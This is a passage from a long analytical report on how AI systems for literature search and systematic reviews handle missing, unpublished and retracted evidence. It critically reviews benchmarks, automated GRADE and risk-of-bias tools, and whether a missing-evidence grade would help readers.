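The 17% figure is a poor guide to how well any particular tool performs. Adam's review covers studies found up to October 2025, so it misses the newest tools, and recall depends heavily on the test. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, report that TrialMind, a system for clinical evidence, had a recall of 71% to 83% on a benchmark of 100 published reviews. The human-written searches in the same benchmark had a recall of only 14% to 23%, which suggests they were much simpler than a librarian's search for a full systematic review.

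Recall also does not show whether the missed studies had different results from the rest, and so whether missing them biased the average or only made it less precise. Adam says that searches should be "comprehensive (or at least not biased)", but recall measures only comprehensiveness.

More recently, Cruz and colleagues described in more detail how an AI search can fail. They built PARIS, a system in which one AI agent directs 15 others through a literature review, and ran it twice in October 2026. One run used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review AI methods for systematic reviews. For most queries, the search agent captured only the first five or six records, because it read truncated web pages instead of paging through the database. It also stored one-sentence snippets, typically 68 characters long, in place of abstracts.

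The finished review reported that its collection contained no papers on removing duplicate records. Cruz and colleagues point out that automated tools for this already exist, so the search had missed relevant literature, which a reader could not have known from the review alone.

The other run used Claude Opus 5.5 to review studies of AI chatbots and university students' learning. Its first search took only the first page of results for each query, because a template specified about 200 papers. An automated check then found that only one of the 79 included studies was from before 2023, and that nine works cited by several of the included papers were missing. The researcher chose to search again, and the number of studies from before 2023 rose to 19.

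A current system can therefore detect and recover some unretrieved evidence. But this check relies on publication dates and citations, which cannot reveal unpublished studies. Cruz and colleagues warn that a collection can score well on their quality index and still lack relevant studies.

### Paywalls, languages and trial registers

An assistant may find a record but be unable to read the article. In the Opus run, PARIS obtained the full text of 56 of the 100 included studies. In its second round of searching, it could download only 31% of the articles, mostly because the others were behind paywalls. The Sonnet run obtained the full text of only 24% of its included studies because it looked only on the preprint server arXiv and stopped after 30 papers. An assistant should tell readers why full texts are missing, because they could fix a problem like the Sonnet run's by running the system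 again.

Older studies can also be hard to obtain. When Huang and Lin used LUMEN to compare two types of gallbladder surgery, it could not include nine of the 15 studies in the reference review because PDFs from before 2000 were unavailable. Its estimates still pointed the same way as the published ones on all four outcomes they compared. Losing these studies did not change the conclusion, at least if the conclusion is only about which operation did better.

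Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2025) note in *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* that copyright covers even abstracts, which is a particular problem for open-source systems. They warn that a model with partial access can still mislead readers by writing a compelling account.

Systems also differ in how they treat studies in other languages. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a pipeline that covers only English-language literature. It could miss most of the trials of the hives drugs that Guyatt and colleagues discuss, because those trials were in Chinese. PARIS translates abstracts and does not exclude records because of their language, but translation helps only with records that the search returns. In the Opus run, six of the 192 records from the first search were not in English.

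By default, LUMEN, meta-pipe and PARIS search article databases and preprint servers but not trial registers. They therefore cannot detect a registered trial that has no results, the kind of gap ROB-ME's developers consider most useful to investigate. Elicit's systematic-review product does search ClinicalTrials.gov. Such a search could reveal many gaps, because most of the unreported trials in the Basel group's 2016 set had a register entry.

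### Whether models recognise insufficient evidence

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested 24 models without having them search for studies. They gave the models the abstracts or full texts of the studies that Cochrane reviewers had used, then asked 284 questions based on the conclusions of 100 reviews. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The models could also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

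Part of the MedEvidence benchmark tests whether a model detects that a result is absent. The correct answer to these questions was "insufficient data", because the Cochrane reviewers said that no study investigated the question or had enough data to analyse it. The models received studies that came close to addressing the question, such as a trial of the right treatments that did not cover the outcome. "Uncertain effect" was correct when the reviewers analysed some data but could not reach a firm conclusion.

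The best model, DeepSeek V3, answered 62% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 60%. On average, the models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", slightly worse when it was "no difference" or "insufficient data", and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They were therefore better at recognising absent data than inconclusive data. Instead of expressing uncertainty, they often gave a more definite answer that seemed plausible. All 24 models date from May 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

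Polzak and colleagues also argue that the models were not sceptical enough of weak studies. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. Part of that drop may arise because the researchers had DeepSeek V3 itself judge what each study showed. If it misread a study, that error could make the study count as disagreeing with the review and also lead the model to the wrong final answer.

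The benchmark probably makes missing evidence look easier to handle than it is. Polzak and colleagues used only reviews whose included studies all had abstracts in PubMed. If a review had averaged results, they kept a question only when studies with usable figures made up at least 75% of the weight in the average. They most often discarded a conclusion because the abstracts left out the outcome or gave no clear statistics for it. An assistant that reads abstracts will often find the same information missing.

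A model can also drop information about gaps when it summarises a study. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. It looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping a quantity, restating a past-tense result as a general truth in the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

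Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the models' summaries contained one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model, tested in March 2025 | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
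| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee's most quoted finding is that three of these models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Those figures are the differences between the models' percentages and the 20% for the original abstracts. In a separate comparison using full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts' summaries.

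A statement about missing evidence is also a qualification that a model can drop, although this experiment did not involve missing studies. If "pain fell in the three trials that reported it" becomes "the injection reduces pain", the reader no longer knows that other trials may not have reported pain. Telling a model to be accurate does not seem to reliably preserve such details, since it made three of the four models in the table worse.

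### Retracted papers

Retractions should be easier to handle than unpublished studies, because journals announce them and public databases list them. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites two experiments from 2025 in which chatbots handled retractions badly. Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o-mini write 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other concerns. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. Yao and colleagues found that three chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok) drew on 84 of 93 retracted stem cell articles when answering questions.

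These results may reflect missing information rather than poor judgement, because a model that works only from a paper's text and its training data may have no way to learn of a later retraction. An assistant could solve much of the problem by checking each paper against the retraction records in Retraction Watch or Crossref. Similarly, developers need to make the assistant check a trial register for unreported trials, because the published articles may not mention them at all.

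### What automated review pipelines report about missing studies

Some automated pipelines run statistical tests for missing studies. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes a research question and produces a full meta-analysis. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Bobrovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes another, otto-SR, which was used to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. A revised abstract lists otto-SR's tasks as screening, data extraction and assessing risk of bias.

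| System | Check for missing studies |
|---|---|
| AutoSynthesis | Funnel plot, Egger's test and trim-and-fill |
| meta-pipe | Funnel plot, Egger's or Peters' test and trim-and-fill, with a warning below ten studies; suggested GRADE judgement on publication bias for a human to review |
| LUMEN | Automated GRADE assessment; no separate test described |
| otto-SR | None among the tasks listed in its abstract |
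| PARIS | None |

PRISMA 2020, a checklist of what systematic reviews should report, has two items on the risk of bias due to missing results. Cruz and colleagues mark both as "not implemented" in PARIS, though in the Sonnet run the agent that reviewed the draft recommended adding a note on publication bias. Without an assessment of that bias, the note could only be a general caveat that would fit almost any review.

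Taherinezhad and colleagues tested AutoSynthesis on whether language models write more persuasive messages than people do, and compared its result with a human meta-analysis of seven studies. The system retrieved five of the seven. Its search missed one, and it could not obtain a PDF of the other. The researchers also give a "corrected" figure of six out of seven, apparently by excusing one of these failures. That may be a fair way to score the system, but the excused study is still missing from its average.

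A larger loss came later, when AutoSynthesis used only eight of the 19 papers it had judged eligible, because the others lacked enough statistical information or the system could not extract it. Some of the unused papers may have been relevant studies without a usable result, which a reviewer using ROB-ME would record as possible known missing results. The system logs its reasons for excluding papers, so it already collects some of the information needed for a missing-evidence grade. But Taherinezhad and colleagues describe no step for assessing whether the excluded papers would have changed the average.

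AutoSynthesis estimated a standardised difference of 0.143 in favour of the language models, while the human reviewers estimated 0.020. Taherinezhad and colleagues call this strong agreement because the two estimates are within 0.20 of each other. That standard is too loose, because an AutoSynthesis estimate of −0.15, which would mean that people were more persuasive, would also have passed. The system's 95% confidence interval, 0.059 to 0.226, excludes the human estimate. A reader who had decided in advance that an effect below 0.10 was too small to matter would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two analyses.

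It is hard to say how much of the difference came from missing studies. Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute it more to retrieval than to the statistical analysis, but the system also included three studies that the human reviewers had not, one of them by mistake. Even the effect sizes that could be matched correlated only moderately (0.69).

Egger's test indicated small-study effects in both the automated analysis (P = 0.006) and the human one (P = 0.018). Missing studies are only one possible cause of these effects. The automated test used 20 effect sizes from eight studies, and results from the same study are not independent. Counting effect sizes instead of studies can therefore make a meta-analysis look large enough for the test when it has fewer than ten studies.

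Lin and Yeh have published no test results for meta-pipe, but they discuss how errors accumulate. If each of ten stages were 95% accurate and the errors were independent, only about 60% of the work would be free of errors. They think this figure overstates the problem, partly because a study the pipeline wrongly rejects is "simply absent". But an absent study can still bias the average, and unlike a wrong number, it leaves nothing in the final report for a reader to check.

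AI can also reduce the amount of evidence that reviews miss. In tests of screening, otto-SR kept 96.7% of eligible studies, compared with 81.7% for human reviewers. Cao and colleagues report that it found a median of two eligible studies per Cochrane review that the original reviewers had probably missed. In the new analyses, two of the 12 reviews gained statistically significant results and one lost significance. Some of these changes may be due to studies published after the original reviews, but they show that a better or more recent search can change a statistical conclusion.

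Measuring an assistant's agreement with published human reviews, or its recall against them, cannot reveal bias from unpublished studies. An assistant that reproduced the published evidence on reboxetine before 2010 would have scored well on both measures but overstated the drug's benefit.

LUMEN's main accuracy result is also limited because it compares only the direction of effects. Its estimates pointed the same way as published ones on all 13 outcomes that Huang and Lin compared, but missing evidence often changes the size of an effect without reversing it. The journal and FDA estimates for antidepressants differ in size, yet they would also count as full agreement by this measure.

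### Whether AI pipelines amplify publication bias

Chauhan argues that AI systems could make publication bias worse at each stage of their work. The argument starts from a quantity called the null result gap:

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

For psychology, Chauhan assumes that the literature presents 92% of hypotheses as successful and uses a replication rate of 36%, which gives a gap of 0.56. The estimated gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. The gap measures missing studies only indirectly, because a published result can also fail to replicate if the original study was small or the researchers tried several analyses.

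Chauhan then supposes that an AI pipeline favours positive results by a factor of 1.4 when it retrieves papers, 1.3 when it writes about them and 1.2 when another model evaluates the output. The "amplification index" is the product of these multipliers:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 2.18

The multipliers are assumptions. Chauhan calls them first-order estimates and says they are not measurements of a working system. The paper is also inconsistent about the index. It defines the index as the product of the three multipliers, but then calculates it for psychology with the gap included:

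0.56 × 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.22

The second figure, 1.22, is hard to interpret because the gap is a difference between two proportions and cannot exceed 1. Chauhan says the figure is not a probability and represents a "saturated" system with little remaining pressure to represent negative evidence, but the paper does not show how to observe such a state.

The evidence behind the multipliers is also weak. Chauhan bases the retrieval multiplier partly on the TESS survey experiments, where strong results were much more likely to be published than null ones. But that filtering happened before any AI system searched the literature, so it is already part of the gap. The writing multiplier draws on Peters and Chin-Yee, who measured whether summaries were too broad, not whether they were too positive, and a summary can overgeneralise a null result too. For the evaluation multiplier, Chauhan cites findings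 that AI judges prefer longer answers and answers they see first, but neither is a preference for positive results.

Chauhan replies that the exact values don't matter, because even three multipliers of 1.1 would multiply the bias by 1.33. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index can never show that a pipeline reduces the bias, as a system that searched trial registers might.

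The underlying concern is still plausible, especially for retrieval. Many AI systems retrieve text that resembles the query, and a query phrased as a hypothesis may match supportive abstracts better than null ones. An assistant that relies on abstracts would be particularly likely to miss null results, because Briggs and colleagues found few abstracts that reported only null results.

Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that using self-control temporarily exhausts it. A large replication in 2016 found little support for the theory. An assistant that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose treatments based on the theory, even if all its citations were genuine. Researchers could test for this by starting with a known set of studies and measuring how the share of null results changes from that set to the papers an assistant retrieves, and then to its final summary.

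Lee is more hopeful about what AI could do with null results. Lee argues that researchers used to leave failed studies unpublished because finding a relevant failure was harder than repeating the experiment, but that publishing failures is now worthwhile because language models can search and compare records so easily. As early evidence, Lee cites Toniato and colleagues (2025), who improved a language model's predictions of chemical reactions by training it on failed reactions as well as successful ones. Lee also proposes, but has not run, experiments on whether models overestimate the success of clinical trials and whether records of failures correct this.

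Lee's explanation of why failures go unpublished is incomplete. Most of the TESS researchers who gave reasons thought their null results were unpublishable, and drug companies can profit from withholding unfavourable trials. Making searches easier doesn't change either reason. Lee acknowledges that a system for publishing failures is useless if nobody contributes to it, and that universities would have to reward researchers for contributing.

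Assistants could start using the failures and null results that are already public. Many trials have results in a register but no journal article, and an assistant could find these results without any change in researchers' incentives. AutoSynthesis, LUMEN, meta-pipe and PARIS do not search a trial register by default. Whether AI reduces publication bias or adds to it may therefore depend partly on which sources developers include.

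## Tests of whether AI can make the grading judgement

Few automated pipelines look for missing studies, but developers could add that step if models were good enough at the judgements involved. To grade the risk, an assistant has to find which results are missing, work out why, decide whether they matter and combine the answers into a rating. Researchers have tested AI systems on parts of this work, usually by comparing them with human reviewers. The systems are good at applying fixed rules and fairly good at reading trial reports. There is much less evidence on how well they assess publication bias, and no study seems to have tested an AI system on ROB-ME, the tool Page and colleagues designed for this judgement.

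### Automated GRADE ratings

Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, used 13,440 bodies of evidence from 2,252 Cochrane reviews to train and test a classifier. Each body of evidence was the set of studies behind one outcome. The classifier had to predict why the reviewers had lowered the GRADE rating, using passages from the review and figures such as the number of participants.

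The researchers scored it with F1, which combines precision (here, the share of the classifier's warnings that were right) with recall (the share of real cases it caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For risk of bias in the trials, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.92, which gives an F1 of 0.78. Both have to be reasonably high for a good score, so a classifier can't succeed by flagging everything or almost nothing. The same classifier scored 0.75 for imprecision, but only 0.31 for inconsistency, 0.41 for indirectness (a poor match between the studies and the question) and 0.39 for publication bias. A version that predicted all the reasons together did a little better on publication bias, at 0.44. The first classifier's score for publication bias depended heavily on what the researchers gave it:

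| Version | F1 for publication bias |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.08 |
| Original training data | 0.02 |
| Extra examples of publication bias | 0.39 |
| Extra examples, but no text from the review | 0.19 |

The task was difficult partly because reviewers seldom lower a rating for publication bias. They had done so in only 519 of about 10,800 training cases, or 5%. The score halved without the review's text, because that text included the abstract and the reviewers' conclusions, where they often discuss weaknesses in the evidence. An assistant producing its own synthesis would have no such text.

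Several later tools barely address publication bias or omit it. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, which matched human ratings for 63.2% of 115 Cochrane reviews. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.44. In their abstract, the developers report separate scores for the number of participants, risk of bias, heterogeneity and the quality of the review's methods, but none for publication bias.

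Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, got much better results on an easier task. They wrote decision rules for three GRADE domains: study limitations, indirectness and inconsistency. Across 374 comparisons of treatments, the overall ratings matched the reviewers' final ones in all 292 that had a single study and in 96% of the other 82. But studies can't be inconsistent with each other when there is only one. The reviewers also saw the suggested rating before giving their own, which probably increased agreement. And because people had already rated each study for bias and indirectness, the results show only that software can reliably combine human judgements.

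*GUIDE* (2026), a pipeline that drafts clinical guidelines, also leaves out publication bias. Two AI agents rate the other four GRADE domains in parallel, and an expert decides when they disagree. This check cannot catch a problem that neither agent considers. Under GRADE, publication bias can only lower the rating of a set of randomised trials, so a tool that omits it will tend to overstate the certainty of the evidence.

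Šuster and colleagues describe an older design, the Semi-automated Quality Assessment Tool, that does cover missing evidence. People answer a checklist of questions, and the tool applies a model of GRADE to their answers to give a probability for each possible judgement in all five domains. Probabilities suit a missing-evidence grade, but people still do the hardest part of the work when they answer the checklist.

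The GRADE Working Group, which develops the rating system, is building an official tool called GRADErater. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-enabled GRADE* that GRADE experts have validated the project's decision rules for every domain, which should include publication bias. The group was still evaluating the first version and had not yet sought formal approval. The paper's abstract does not set out the publication-bias rule or report any test of it. If that rule relies mainly on funnel plots, for example, GRADErater's publication-bias ratings will be unreliable for the many meta-analyses with fewer than ten studies.

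Gordon Guyatt, one of the creators of GRADE, is working with colleagues on another AI instrument. In *GRADE Meets AI* (2026), Guyatt lists what a human reviewer must still specify, including the smallest effect that would matter to patients and whether to use a fixed-effect or random-effects model. Both choices affect whether missing results would change a conclusion, so an assistant would have to ask the user about them or state its own assumptions before grading the risk.

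### Selective reporting within trials

An assistant also has to judge whether investigators left results out of published trials. Cochrane's original tool for assessing trials covers such omissions, but its successor, RoB 2, covers only the choice of which result to report.

*Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) tested models on the original tool, using 100 trials from ten published meta-analyses. Software called GEPA wrote and refined the instructions for each model. The table gives the share of selective-reporting judgements that matched the reviewers', plus a comparison row.

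| Model | Agreement on selective reporting |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 80% |
| A program that always answers "low risk" | 89% |

A program that rated every trial "low risk" would have agreed with the reviewers more often than any of the three models did, because the reviewers had rated 89 of the trials "low risk", 11 "unclear" and none "high risk". Kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was close to zero for all three models. Li and colleagues argue that raw agreement is the better measure here because kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates. They are right about kappa, but raw agreement is no better if a program can get the top score without reading the trials. Since the reviewers rated no trial "high risk", the test also could not show whether any model can detect selective reporting.

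The smaller models often answered "unclear" unless the report compared its outcomes directly with a registered plan. Claude more readily accepted a report that mentioned a protocol or registration and set out its outcomes in detail, so it agreed with the reviewers more often. But the models saw only the trial report, and investigators who drop an unfavourable outcome can still report the others in detail. Without the register entry, "unclear" is arguably the better answer. In *Zero- and Few-Shot Prompting of Generative Large Language Models Provides Weak Assessment*, Šuster, Baldwin and Verspoor (2024) had already suggested giving models protocols and register entries for some parts of the assessment.

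In *ROBOTO2*, Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 245 children's trials that experts had rated by hand with RoB 2. Given the full paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.77 on questions about selection of the reported result, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3. Chintalapati and colleagues think these questions are hard partly because they may require information from outside the paper.

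Human assessors found the tool hard too. When two of them rated the same 20 trials, kappa was 0.40 across all the questions. That may even be flattering, since both worked with the AI system's suggestions in front of them. (Kappa and F1 measure different things, so these figures do not show whether the models or the people did better.)

### Following the rules of a tool

Like ROB-ME, RoB 2 has an algorithm that proposes a judgement. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could follow it. Each model answered RoB 2's 22 questions about a trial and gave its own judgement for each of the five domains. The researchers then compared those judgements with the ones the algorithm would give based on the model's answers.

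The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the algorithm on 88% of domain judgements but was consistent from start to finish in only 45% of assessments. Most of that drop comes from errors adding up across the five domains. If errors are independent, a model that is consistent on 88% of domains will be consistent on all five only about half the time. Letting ordinary software apply the algorithm improved accuracy for every model, so an assistant using ROB-ME should do that too and use the model only to answer the questions.

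Huang and colleagues compared the sentences each model quoted as evidence for its answers with those that human reviewers had quoted. Even when the quotations closely matched, the models reached a different judgement from the reviewers in 19% to 40% of cases.

They also report that 32% to 48% of all judgements were correct even though the model's quotations had no close match, and call these "blind guesses". That label is too harsh, because a model may have quoted a different sentence that supports the same judgement. The rate also depends on how closely the quotations have to match. For Gemini 3 Flash, it was 46.5% under the strictest standard and 3.1% under the loosest.

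### Appraising published reviews, and working with people

AMSTAR 2, like ROBIS, is a checklist for judging a finished systematic review. Both cover the reviewers' methods, including whether they looked for publication bias. Checking those methods is different from judging whether evidence is missing, but it would help an assistant that summarises published reviews.

Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated analyses of risk of bias and critical appraisal of systematic reviews*, compared four chatbots with human experts on 20 reviews. Gemini did best, agreeing with the experts on 58% of ROBIS judgements and 70% of AMSTAR 2 judgements. Some of the chatbots underestimated the risk of bias, which is the more dangerous error for readers relying on the review. Models may do better with simpler questions. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment*, the best model was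 over 80% accurate on every item of a checklist with two possible answers per item. Across 60 repeats of the assessment, its answers to 18 of the 27 items never changed.

Woelfle and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, tested people and models, alone and together, on 112 reviews. On the original AMSTAR checklist, individual people matched a human consensus on 89% of ratings, and individual models on 53% to 74%. The researchers then accepted a rating only if a person and a model agreed. The accepted ratings matched the consensus 91% to 95% of the time, but the researchers had to defer 27% to 30% of ratings.

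The gain is smaller than it looks, because the deferred ratings are probably the harder ones. If people were right 89% of the time overall, then by these figures they were right on about 75% to 84% of the deferred ratings. A model's disagreement is therefore only weak evidence that the person made a mistake. It is still a reasonable way to decide where a second human reviewer should spend time, provided the first reviewer rates the review before seeing the model's answer.

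### Matching register entries to articles

Finding known missing results is the most mechanical part of the job. The assistant has to list the registered trials on a question, find the articles that report them, and compare the planned outcomes with the published ones. Matching an article to its trial is easy if the article gives the registration number, but many articles omit it or give it only in the full text.

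*Linking Trials to Publications* describes a free tool that predicts which articles report the results of a trial in ClinicalTrials.gov. Its developers report reasonably high precision, but the tool can miss articles when the registration number isn't explicit. They have therefore also started searching the full text for registration numbers.

Missed articles matter more here than in an ordinary search. Suppose, with invented figures, that a register lists 100 completed trials, that 80 have published results, and that the tool finds the articles for 90% of those 80. It will miss eight, so the assistant will report 28 unpublished trials instead of 20, and more than a quarter of the 28 will be false alarms. The opposite error, linking an unpublished trial to an article about a different study, is harder to notice because the trial drops off the list.

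The list is short enough for people to check for both errors, for example by contacting the investigators, as the Basel group did. An assistant could at least give the registration number of each trial that seems unpublished and say where it looked for an article.

Language models also seem able to compare outcomes. When researchers had them compare successive versions of a register entry and flag changes to the main outcome, the models were right about nine times in ten. This can reveal that investigators switched outcomes during a trial. To find an outcome that investigators never reported, a model would have to compare the register entry with the article, which is harder because articles describe outcomes less uniformly and may put some in supplements. The models also need testing on outcomes that investigators are known to have withheld.

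### Agreement with reviewers is not accuracy

Most of these tests treat the human judgement as the correct answer. That standard is weak for missing evidence because reviewers rarely find out what the missing results were. For example, a model would score well if it repeated the doubtful low-risk ratings in Hansen and colleagues' stem cell review.

The choice of human standard also makes a large difference. In the data that Šuster and colleagues used, reviewers lowered the GRADE rating for publication bias about 5% of the time. When Kanukula and colleagues had pairs of assessors apply ROB-ME, 44% of the judgements were "high risk" and only 10% were "low risk". The two samples covered different kinds of research, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a model trained on the GRADE ratings would probably flag a risk in almost no cases, while one trained on the ROB-ME judgements would flag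 one in nearly all.

Disagreement between people also limits how well a model can score. Kanukula's pairs of assessors disagreed on 24 of their 42 meta-analyses, so any answer on those would contradict at least one pair. Even a model that was always right could therefore match the pairs on at most 30 of the 42 on average, or 71%. A lower score wouldn't establish whether the model was worse or better than the assessors.

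### Models that have seen the answer

A model can also do well because it has found or remembered the reviewers' conclusion. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) measured how much access to the published answer helps. Four open-weight models searched PubMed and Europe PMC to answer 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. When the models were allowed to find the reviews, they gave a GRADE rating within one level of the correct one in 96% to 98% of attempts.

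This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "moderate" would have been within one level on 55 of the 65 questions, or 85%. The models had also retrieved the relevant review in at least 83% of attempts, so they were mostly reporting the review's rating rather than judging the evidence themselves. Even so, 114 of the 639 answers from models that had read the review described the effect more confidently than the rating justified.

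Gumus then hid the Cochrane reviews for 40 of the questions and limited the search to material available when the reviewers searched. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 that also covers effects, harms and citations, fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.32–0.57. Models ran out of steps and gave no answer in 43 of 160 attempts, so some of the drop didn't reflect their judgement. Doubling the step limit raised two models' scores by about 0.29 on the questions where models had run out. Most of the gap remained, though some of it may be unavoidable because a model can't always reconstruct a review's estimate from earlier publications.

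The benchmark does not score publication bias separately, and the models had no tool for searching trial registers. Gumus also tested only models that run on a laptop, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better. But the drop shows why a high score on published reviews is weak evidence of how a model would rate a question that nobody has reviewed.

Memorization is an even bigger problem for tests of missing evidence, because models are likely to have been trained on accounts of the best-known cases. If a model rated the early evidence on reboxetine as high-risk, the rating might be based on how much evidence was missing, or on training data that described how the case ended.

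Researchers can also leak answers by accident if they keep adjusting a model's instructions until it does well on the test questions. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 440 tests from 229 studies. In only one of those tests did the researchers report fixing the test set before they refined the instructions. Others may have done so without reporting it, but readers cannot tell which scores to trust.

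### What to delegate

An assistant can already search registers and extract the planned outcomes and sample sizes. Ordinary software can then apply ROB-ME's algorithm and calculate how unfavourable the missing results would have to be to change the conclusion. Mistakes in this work are fairly easy to correct if the assistant links each figure to its source.

A person should check any claim that a trial has no published results, since missing one article can cause a reported trial to be counted as unreported. A person should also check the assistant's explanation for a missing result. A model can draft a reason why investigators might have omitted it, but the tests of selective reporting give little reason to trust that explanation without review, particularly if the model was given only the article.

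There is almost no evidence on whether AI can make the most important judgement, which is how likely the missing results are to change the conclusion. Current models may be good at it, and may even be better than reviewers, who often disagree with each other. Until someone compares the models' predictions with missing results that later became available, an assistant's missing-evidence grade is best treated as a draft for a person to review.

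## Whether a grade helps or misleads readers

Even an accurate missing-evidence grade would help little if readers ignored it, misunderstood it or trusted it too much. Nobody seems to have tested such a grade on readers. The most direct evidence comes from focus groups that read research summaries mentioning publication bias, and from a laboratory experiment on selectively shared information. Experiments on evidence labels, stated uncertainty and AI warnings are relevant only by analogy.

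### The case for a grade

A fluent answer gives readers no sign that anything is missing, and people often fail to allow for what they can't see. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers but showed them only a selected sample. A substantial fraction averaged only the numbers they saw.

Suppose the numbers are 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants see only the three above 100. A participant who averages those three gets 130, although the true average is 100. A second participant, who knows that the hidden numbers lie between 50 and 100, could assume about 75 for each and get 102.5. Readers who take an average of published trials at face value make the same mistake as the first participant.

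*Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), a theoretical paper on learning from incomplete data, reports that most of Enke's participants either ignored the selection entirely or corrected for it fully. The paper predicts that clear reminders of selection make people less likely to ignore it, but does not test this. A missing-evidence grade would be such a reminder.

Expertise may not be enough to protect readers from flawed AI output. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions containing deliberate errors, and its diagnostic scores were significantly lower than the other group's. An omission is probably harder to notice than an error, because there is no false statement to check.

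A general caveat could also warn readers that studies may be missing, but it would be the same for every answer, and the risk varies a great deal, for example between trials sponsored by companies and trials with other sponsors. An assistant that has information about these differences but uses the same caveat every time is withholding something useful.

Assistants can also search trial registers for missing evidence with little extra work. Human reviewers sometimes skip this step, as they did in the lung surgery and stem cell meta-analyses.

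Finally, people can check a grade, whereas a statement that "some studies may be missing" can hardly turn out to be wrong. If an assistant grades some conclusions as high-risk and others as low-risk, researchers can check whether the high-risk ones change more often, and users can compare the grades that different assistants give to the same question.

### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that an assistant can't tell from the studies it has found how many it has missed. The antidepressant funnel plots, for example, showed no sign of the missing trials. A grade based on such data would be a guess, but readers could mistake it for a measurement.

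Advocates of grading can reply that the best evidence comes from outside the meta-analysis, from registers, protocols and regulators' files. This reply works well for recent drug trials but poorly for fields where researchers seldom register their studies. In those fields, an assistant should say that it can't assess the risk, because a middle grade would suggest that it had looked and found moderate cause for concern.

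Another worry is that a "low risk" label will falsely reassure readers. The harm depends on how accurate the grades are. In an invented example, missing evidence would change nine of 100 conclusions. An assistant grades 20 of the 100 as high-risk, including six of those nine, and the rest as low-risk. A reader who checks only the high-risk conclusions will find those six with a fifth of the work of checking all 100, but will miss the other three, which are about 4% of the conclusions graded low-risk.

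If the assistant assigned the same grades at random, about seven of the 80 conclusions graded low risk would change. The label would then carry no information, but readers might still skip checking because of it. Nobody has measured how accurate AI grades are, so the possibility of misleading readers is a strong reason not to show unreviewed "low risk" grades yet.

An assistant might instead avoid committing itself by grading nearly everything "some concerns". Human reviewers come fairly close to this. In the ROBUST project, nine in ten ROB-ME judgements were either "some concerns" or "high risk".

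The calculations in earlier sections can make a middle grade more informative. Two conclusions might both deserve "some concerns", but one could change if the missing trials found no effect, and the other only if they found serious harm. An assistant that reports these figures helps readers distinguish between conclusions with the same grade. If it cannot calculate them and gives almost every answer the same grade, a general caveat would be just as informative.

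A grade can also make the assistant's own failures look like faults in the literature. If an assistant with a faulty search, like the one in the first PARIS run, reported a "high risk of missing evidence", a reader might distrust researchers who had published everything, when the assistant should have searched again. Wrong labels can do damage in other settings too. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* reports that AI fact checks sometimes had this effect in an experiment with 2,159 participants.

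An assistant could grade only the risk from unreported results and list separately what it could not find or open. This works for a paywalled article, but less well for a registered trial with no matching article, because the results may be unreported or the assistant may have failed to find them. The assistant should tell the reader that it doesn't know which.

Many questions don't need a grade. Someone who asks what dose a particular trial used wants a number from one report. Extra material can also make an answer less useful. Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues (2021), in *How to Put It Plainly?*, tested ways of writing lay summaries of psychological meta-analyses in two randomised studies, with 2,288 and 2,211 participants, and found that too much statistical detail made the summaries worse for readers.

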